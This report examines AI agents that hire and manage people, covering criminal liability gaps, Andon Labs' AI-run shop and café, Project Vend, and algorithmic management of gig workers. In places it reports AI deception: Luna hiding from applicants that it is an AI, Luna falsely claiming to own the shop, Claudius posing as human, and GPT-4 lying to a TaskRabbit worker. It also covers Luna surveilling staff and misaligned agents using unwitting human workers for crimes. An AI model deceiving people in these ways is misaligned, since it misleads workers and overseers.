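In one scenario, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent goes beyond it. For example, an agent told to make a lot of money starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to set up the company and organise meetings. In another, nobody can identify the user, so a court can't tell whether the agent followed instructions or departed from them. In the third, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime. The agents recruit more agents and human workers, each of whom may know only part of the plan. Krook later adds a lone user who gets around an AI's safeguards to commit a crime, and a group of users with no clear leader.

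Under the innocent agent principle, a worker who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is not guilty, and the person who arranged it is guilty as if he had done it himself. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of the child's murder, but his wife was not. A worker who helps with a crime is guilty as an accessory only if he knew the essential facts that made it a crime. If he suspected the truth and deliberately avoided asking, his ignorance may not be a defence.

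The principle works well when there is a person like Saunders to convict, but an AI can't take his place because the law doesn't treat it as a person with a guilty mind. Krook mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouraging replies. A human who sent those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would each be liable in his five scenarios. Of the 20 results, one is a clear case of liability, for a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party isn't liable. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of those nine results are for the AI itself.

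The scenario of the misaligned agent is still worrying. If neither the user nor the developer intended or foresaw the crime, only the hired worker might be guilty, and if he knew nothing, nobody is. When the user is anonymous, the worker may also be the only person the police can find, which Krook expects would give them a strong incentive to hold him responsible. In Thompson's basic game, an AI buys what it wants because punishment would make theft the worse option. But criminal law can't punish a misaligned AI, so the people the AI hired might bear the risk of punishment instead.

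### Paid sabotage and proposals for reform

Human organisers already recruit strangers online for crimes. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Dylan Earl organised the attack for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation he was in contact with online. A jury convicted three other men of arson, and in October 2025 a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

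The arson charge did not depend on whether the men knew about Wagner. People who know what they are doing can be guilty even if they don't know whom they are working for, and the same would be true if an AI had paid them. The gap that Krook describes is therefore limited to errands that look lawful to the people who carry them out. The London case also suggests that an organiser can find paid helpers remotely, even for serious crimes, though the helpers may well be caught.

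Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that they meant harm or were careless. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is responsible for the harm it does if he knew it was dangerous. He also suggests making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole, and courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as they can in Australia. He rejects prosecuting the AI, partly because a user could open a new chat and commit the same crime.

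The case for holding users and developers responsible is fairly strong because users can limit what an agent spends and developers can test it before release. Now that the UK AI Security Institute has reported agents deceiving strangers, developers would also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such deception.

Strict liability for workers is harder to defend. Somebody paid $25 for an errand is unlikely to find out what it is for, and in February he couldn't tell from the listings on RentAHuman whether software had posted them. The threat of prosecution would give workers a reason to refuse strange jobs, which might make refusal a better check on AI. But cautious workers would lose jobs to people who didn't know the law or needed the money too badly to care.

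A marketplace can spot patterns that individual workers can't. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that it tell workers how each listing was posted, require a human to approve risky listings, and require hirers to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task. These measures would be cheap and would probably prevent much crude abuse. An AI hiding its purpose could still divide the work between several accounts or marketplaces, so that no single company would see all of it.

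## Shops and cafés run by AI with human staff

It is often unclear whether an AI or a person posted a job on RentAHuman. There is less doubt that AI manages two small businesses that Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened in April 2026. One agent runs a shop in San Francisco and another runs a café in Stockholm. Both have hired people and give them instructions, and reporters have visited both places.

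### How an AI opened a shop and hired its staff

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood with plenty of passing customers. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna runs the shop, Andon Market, by email and telephone, and watches it through security cameras.

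Luna originally ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December, a tablet on the counter showed the name of a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). Most of what reporters have described happened under older models, so Luna may no longer make some of the same mistakes.

Luna needed people to look after the shop floor and handle the goods. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them jobs after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. By August it had hired three people, at least one of them part-time, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

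Andon Labs acknowledged in its launch post that an applicant could get through much of the hiring process without learning that the manager was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises the post as saying that Luna chose not to tell candidates when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. The Next Web reports that Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless asked. Luna explained that putting this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

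This was milder than GPT-4's lie in the TaskRabbit test, but the motive was similar, since Luna expected honesty to drive workers away. It may have been wrong. RentAHuman has had no trouble attracting workers, and at least one of Luna's first employees was still there in August, long after he learned who the manager was. A law requiring disclosure would probably have worked here, since Andon Labs could have told Luna to obey it.

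### Sales, mistakes and monitoring

Soon after opening, Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports, and they were right. Screens in the shop display its finances, and by mid-September the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. An SFGATE reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

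The $40,000 fall probably understates the losses. Two full-time workers paid $20 an hour would have cost about $37,000 over 23 weeks, leaving very little for rent, stock and computing. Andon Labs was presumably paying some of these costs from other funds. In early December, the tablet on the counter showed $26,247.21, which could be the money left or the shop's total sales.

Luna is far from earning a surplus it could spend on its own purposes. It needs a subsidy to stay open, so whoever provides the subsidy has a great deal of control over it.

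Many of Luna's mistakes came from failing to keep track of things. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, then emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu.

Other problems came from how Andon Labs set up the shop. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. An employee was there, but he had no authority to take payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. Luna relied on people to handle the goods, but staff and customers also relied on Luna to complete a sale. Andon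 Labs could have removed that second dependence by giving the employee a card reader.

Luna can also monitor its staff. According to Claw Times, relaying a report by NBC News, Luna saw a security camera still of an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and added a stricter phone rule to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt dystopian.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts both the surveillance and Luna's false statements as actual harm. The entry draws on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Luna's claim to Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market is easy to check, however, and it is inaccurate because Andon Labs holds the lease.

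The monitoring gave Luna little power over its staff. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the shop and Luna had a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager", partly because it is flexible when employees need time off.

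His refusals are an example of workers using their own judgement, but he refuses only small things, and for the good of the shop. The painter who eventually did the mural had a more serious objection, that Andon Labs was putting workers through experiments that served only the company. The painter described the job as "painting a weird smiley face on a wall for a chatbot" but finished it.

### The first dismissal

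In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. But people at the company had a large part in the decision.

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. Under its rules, three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it had lost track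 of its own rule and did not apply it.

Someone at Andon Labs then asked Luna to find the handbook in its memory and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. The person told Luna that the employee had already received warnings and prompted it further, and Luna then agreed to dismissal. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, and a human carried it out because Luna thought a conversation with a person would be best.

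Andon Labs says that Luna needed "a nudge", which seems too weak a description. The company raised the matter, supplied a missing fact and kept asking after Luna gave a different answer. It would be more accurate to say that the company encouraged Luna to recommend dismissing an employee, then acted on that recommendation.

Andon Labs could test how much its prompts mattered by giving the same records to many copies of Luna, then asking some whether the employee should be fired and others whether the employee deserved another chance. If the answers followed the wording of the question, the prompt largely determined the decision.

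Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and that the experiment did not show an AI would be more ruthless. That is true of what happened, but it isn't very reassuring, since Luna seems to have been lenient mainly because it forgot its rule. A model with a better memory might be much stricter. An agent that noticed every late arrival on camera and applied the handbook as written would have issued the formal warning within a few weeks.

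Workers' reactions varied. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset by the dismissal, since his former colleague had been unreliable, and was more worried that the shop was losing money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found it "nauseating and disgusting" to work under an AI manager. Very few people have worked for Luna, so these reactions are weak evidence of how most employees would feel.

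### Project Vend

Earlier, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius chose what to sell and set the prices, but people had to stock the shelves.

In the first phase, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. According to IntuitionLabs, a trick involving a "legal influencer" got customers discounts and free cubes.

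In the second phase, in late 2025, Claudius ran on newer Claude models and had better tools, including a customer database, a way to track stock and payment links. Another AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The project also expanded to New York and London. Revenue improved and loss-making weeks became rare. Because the models, tools and supervision all changed at about the same time, it's hard to tell which helped most.

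The improvement did not make Claudius much harder to fool. The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock. They even got a PlayStation 5 from it, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

These customers had no formal authority over the agents, yet they could often decide what the agents did. People can therefore persuade an AI, the reverse of the simulated case in which Claude coached a junior researcher. People who work for an AI may be able to talk it out of a harmful plan, or into one that benefits them. This control is fragile, however, because companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI managers not to be talked into things like giving away games consoles.

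### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager is an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself.

Mona did most of the office work needed to start the business. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the baristas make the coffee, prepare the food and serve customers. Mona sends them instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

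Mona's instructions and orders were not always sensible. It bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account of these purchases. The baristas displayed some of them to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". On some days, Mona ordered the bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

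Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, blamed such mistakes on the limited amount of text that Mona can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona no longer takes it into account. The episode with the eggs also shows that Mona relied on the staff for knowledge of the room as well as for manual work. Because it couldn't see the kitchen, it had to rely on what they reported. Better cameras would reduce this dependence much more cheaply than robots could.

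In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Landymore attributes the spending to needless supplies. This is an unfair account of Mona's spending, because the newspaper reported that much of the money went on one-time setup costs.

The later figures are harder to excuse. By November, the café was still making a loss and had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100 a day, whereas the spring figure works out at over $200. Some of the early customers had probably come to see a café run by an AI and did not come back.

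### Formal and practical control

An AI can't legally employ anyone, so a person or company has to employ the staff at each of these businesses. The table separates the legal arrangements from the daily work.

| | Andon Market | Andon Café | Project Vend in Anthropic's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the premises | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs signed the lease | Anthropic |
| Who legally employs the staff | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs | The shop had no staff of its own |
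| Who guarantees their pay | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs | Does not apply |
| Who can overrule or switch off the AI | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Who decides the day's work | Luna, though clerks sometimes ignore it | Mona, with corrections from the baristas | Claudius, often under pressure from customers |

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides by itself. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna says no human gave prior approval for its orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the rota. It reported a broken checkout tool to a human "Board". SFGATE's reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made, and The Next Web wrote that every significant decision had followed a human prompt.

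The Next Web's description fits the dismissal but overlooks the hiring, a consequential task that Luna seems to have handled largely alone. Luna's post is weak evidence because it is also publicity, but its list of routine decisions is plausible, since nobody at Andon Labs would have approved 1,000 toilet seat covers.

Luna directs much of the work, but Andon Labs has control because it chose the goal of making a profit and can close the shop. Andon Labs would also still owe the rent if the shop failed, although Luna wrote in its post that the failure would be its own.

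This bears on premise 6, that whoever sets the tasks and pays for them directs the work. At Andon Market, Luna sets most of the tasks and Andon Labs pays the wages. The company had the final say on a serious decision about an employee. This arrangement also makes Luna a much weaker boss than it could be. Carson can ignore an instruction partly because his pay is guaranteed and Luna can't dismiss him on its own. A clerk whose income depended on an AI's opinion of him would probably have checked the back room.

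The three cases are good evidence that an AI can recruit people, explain a job to them and direct them for months, but they can't show how an AI would behave if it had its own money and nobody could stop it. Luna and Mona spend Andon Labs' money under its supervision, and the company has said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. People can punish an agent in Luna's position, as in Thompson's basic game, so it would have reason to pay its staff and accept review whether its goals were good or bad. Luna also had little chance to choose between paying people and threatening them, because Andon Labs guaranteed the wages whatever Luna did.

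A profitable shop would not answer the question either, because Andon Labs would own the profits. To learn more, researchers would have to watch what the agent did when it believed the money was its own and supervision had ended. A simulation could create that belief safely, but a model might recognise the test, as in the blackmail experiments. Giving an agent that freedom in a real shop would expose the employees to the risk that the experiment was meant to study.

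Andon Labs also chose the setting and much of what the public learned about it. A boutique that sells candles and art prints can close for a day without hurting anyone, so the staff have little leverage and the AI's mistakes are mostly funny. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except to market the company. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they don't want to open a chain and are running the experiment because they believe this future is coming regardless.

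Both accounts may be right. Andon Labs studies how agents fail, but its Y Combinator recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, also says it builds organisations "without humans in the loop". Either a striking success or an amusing failure would bring it attention. Reporters who visited the shop confirmed that it was nearly empty, which makes the poor sales believable, but they could not check in the same way how Luna behaved in months of conversations with its staff.

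In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its AI agents, which have access to email, telephone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Companies that use it could provide evidence from kinds of business that Andon Labs didn't choose, but they would also employ their own staff. Andon Labs promised its shop workers that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now". An ordinary employer using Pion might not make that promise, or might be unable to keep it if its AI manager lost money as steadily as Luna has.

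## Surveys and field studies of workers managed by software

Luna and Mona have managed only a few people, but much simpler software already directs millions of drivers, couriers and warehouse workers. This is called algorithmic management. The software assigns and monitors their work, and may also set their pay, discipline them or dismiss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Many of them depend on the income, so their experience is better evidence than that of RentAHuman's users about whether people keep following software's instructions for pay, and what happens when they refuse.

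People own these systems and choose their targets. An app may assign drivers to passengers, but the company's managers decide whether to aim for shorter waits, cheaper rides or a larger profit on each fare. They can also change the target or switch the system off.

### One driver's shift

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber. From this data we can piece together a driver's day, such as a shift in London from two in the afternoon until midnight.

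Uber doesn't pay a driver while he waits for the software to offer him a trip. He can accept or decline the offer, but he doesn't know how the software chose him. Some drivers suspect that it sends fewer offers to anyone who has just turned down a couple, and one told the researchers that this was "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". A driver's paid time starts when he accepts a trip and sets off to collect the passenger.

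Uber's software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Both vary with the place, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. The app doesn't show the driver what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. One driver who asked anyway found that his passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

Afterwards the passenger can rate the driver. Poor ratings can put his account at risk, and for several years Uber's software could suspend a driver for them without anyone reviewing the case.

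From 2020 to 2024, drivers in the study earned an average of £29.46 per hour on a job, but £15.98 per hour with the app open. At those rates, a driver on a ten-hour shift would earn about £160, spend roughly four and a half hours waiting, and still have to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. Since idle drivers cost Uber nothing, it can have more of them than it needs.

Food delivery works much the same way, although some apps have also limited the shifts couriers can book. A warehouse worker usually earns a fixed hourly wage. A scanner or headset directs her to the next shelf and records how long she takes, and the software flags her if she falls below the rate managers set. Her pay is steadier than the driver's, but she has less freedom because she can't decline the next item.

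### How common the software is

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. It asked about 15 tools, ranging from software that draws up work schedules to software that analyses the tone of employees' calls. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives, for each kind of tool, the share of managers whose firms used at least one.

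| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts if it uses software to allocate shifts, even if the software involves no AI and a manager makes the final decision. Software that penalises workers is much less common. Across the six countries, 14% of managers said their firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% who said their firms used it to reward good performance.

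Most managers like the tools, and 60% said their own decisions had improved. But nearly two thirds of those using them had at least one concern. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that managers couldn't follow the software's logic (27%), and that workers' health was poorly protected (27%). Being unable to follow the logic matters for control, because a manager who can't tell why the software recommends something is badly placed to overrule it, even if she has the right to.

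### What workers report

Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said an algorithm had locked them out of their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That would mean roughly one worker in seven had been locked out by mistake. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

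Drivers in a dozen countries told the same organisation that they accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A falling rating affects a driver who needs the income much as a threat would, even though nobody threatened these drivers directly.

Low pay doesn't necessarily make people leave either. Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. After expenses, the workers earned under €4 an hour, about a third of the minimum wage. Over half said they had gone at least one day in the previous year without a proper meal because they lacked money. They seem more likely to have kept working for lack of alternatives than because they liked the arrangement. One of the British drivers said they had agreed to new pricing and much else "because we do not have any other option".

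Binns and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers found algorithmic management decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones. They also cite a study of couriers for the delivery app Wolt, who found its software less harsh than Uber's. If so, workers' opinions depend a good deal on what the owners have set the software to do. Secrecy probably makes those opinions worse. *Algorithmic management*, from the trade union federation UNI Europa, presents a survey of about 1,400 European workers. Its headline finding is that one in three are in the dark. The federation argues that more openness would make workers more willing to accept the tools.

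### Pay before and after a change in the software

Until 2023, Uber based British fares on time and distance and kept 25%. It then introduced dynamic pricing, first in London in February and across the country by the summer. Binns and colleagues compared drivers' records from before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour with the app open, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
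| Average pay per hour on a job, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Pay per hour with the app open fell by 14%, but pay per hour on a job fell by only 3%, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more of their time waiting for jobs. Based on these figures, drivers spent about 60% of their time with the app open on jobs in the year before the change and 53% in the year after.

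Uber could truthfully say that its average share had not changed, because it paid drivers more than the fare on some cheap trips and kept more than half the fare on some expensive ones. Taking a larger share of the expensive trips brought in more money. The last row exaggerates the effect because its "before" period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, when prices were lower, and Uber's commission was only 20% for the first of those years.

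Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. According to the study, this fall was larger than the one among all drivers, which makes sense only if the £18.52 and £17.07 figures are not adjusted for inflation. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips the software offered.

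Drivers' experience also became much less useful for a while. The researchers trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in the following year. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a score below 0 means they were worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, and one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Drivers could presumably learn the new pattern too, but Uber could change it again, and tacit knowledge gives workers less leverage if the software's owner can suddenly make it obsolete.

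The study is good evidence of what happened to these drivers, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused all of it. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and the study had no comparison group. The drivers also volunteered their data through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for them, so they may have been unhappier than most. Comparing London with cities that switched a few months later would have been more convincing, although most of the drivers worked in London.

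### Log-offs, strikes and evasion

Drivers can sometimes exploit the rules of the software that manages them. In 2019, local television in Washington reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers switched their apps back on. This worked because they shared a car park, could talk to each other and had to stay offline only briefly. The drivers earned more, but Uber and Lyft could still change the pricing rule.

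Strikes have had mixed results. Deliveroo couriers in London protested for about a week in 2016 against a plan to replace hourly pay with a fee per delivery. The company said it wouldn't force them to accept the new terms, but later made fees per delivery standard. Couriers were visible and hard to replace within a week, but over a few years Deliveroo could recruit new ones on different terms.

Software can also make it harder for workers to strike. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it penalised strikers without a manager having to single them out.

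Other workers evade the software individually. In 2020, delivery drivers for Amazon near Chicago hung phones in trees beside pick-up points because the system gave priority to whoever seemed closest. This helped those drivers at the expense of others, and gave none of them any say over the system.

Resistance may be most effective before a firm installs the software. In the OECD survey, managers at European and Japanese firms without such tools gave staff resistance as the second most common reason for not using them, after cost.

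### Court cases and the Uber fine

Workers have won some important cases, but have often had to wait for the benefits. The UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021 that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber still pays only for time on a job. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are still seeking about €450 million from the company.

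The largest case on automated dismissal began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with poor reviews, and could permanently close their accounts if the poor reviews continued. The Dutch data protection authority, which handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

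Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that it had dropped these policies years ago and that people now review such decisions (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The authority agrees that the violations, which occurred from 2018 to 2022, have stopped.

If those 171 drivers had refused to drive, it would hardly have affected Uber. Their complaints mattered because European law already restricted dismissal by software alone, and because a regulator could act for every driver. The fine was about €4.8 million per complainant. But the case took years, and drivers who lost their accounts in the meantime lost their income from Uber.

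### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff need the training and authority to overrule the software. Platforms can't punish them for doing so.

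When a worker loses an account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker.

Other rules address workers' ability to act together. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact each other and may not monitor those conversations. They also may not use personal data to predict whether somebody will join a union or go on strike. These rules could help workers who were hired separately through an app and don't know who the others are.

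The requirement for a human decision could be weak in practice because the directive sets no minimum time for considering a case. An employee who had to decide on 200 suspensions an hour would have 18 seconds for each and would probably approve nearly all of them.

The directive also applies only to platforms that provide a service at a customer's request and at least partly remotely. It normally wouldn't cover a warehouse, and it probably wouldn't cover the café that Mona runs in Stockholm. General data protection law would still restrict fully automated dismissals there.

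Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

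Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to produce one and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this idea because the industry uses subcontractors. Besides the delays, unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

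### California's law on automated dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and its rules start on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The bill reaches beyond platforms to cover public and private employers of any size, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026).

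The law should therefore apply to Luna's shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs' staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, though they had also prompted it. The law's requirement for corroborating evidence is a useful addition to a human signature, because a manager has to look at something other than the software's recommendation.

The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. An earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, was vetoed, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Unions got a protection through the legislature that would have been hard to win one workplace at a time.

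### What this implies for an AI that hires people

Many people will clearly follow detailed instructions from software for pay, even for years. Their behavior is stronger evidence than laboratory studies of obedience, where participants had little to lose by leaving. It also weakens Lee's doubt that people would put up with an AI directing them through earpieces, although a driving app is less intrusive.

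But many of these workers follow the instructions reluctantly. They distrust the software and stay because they need the money. They also know that a company is responsible for the app. Some might refuse the same work from an AI that answered to nobody, while others might not ask who was behind it as long as they were paid.

These studies don't show what a misaligned AI would want. Uber's dispatch software has no plans for its drivers. If it keeps them waiting without pay, that is because people at Uber chose how to pay them and the law has not yet stopped it. A misaligned AI would have different goals and face different risks. It might pay generously to avoid complaints, or treat people worse than any company would because it expected to replace them soon.

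The workers' successes also depended on the software having an owner they could hold responsible. Uber has headquarters regulators can write to, money they can take, and managers who can change the software. An AI that hired drivers through borrowed accounts might have none of these, and a driver who lost work because of it might not know whom to complain about.
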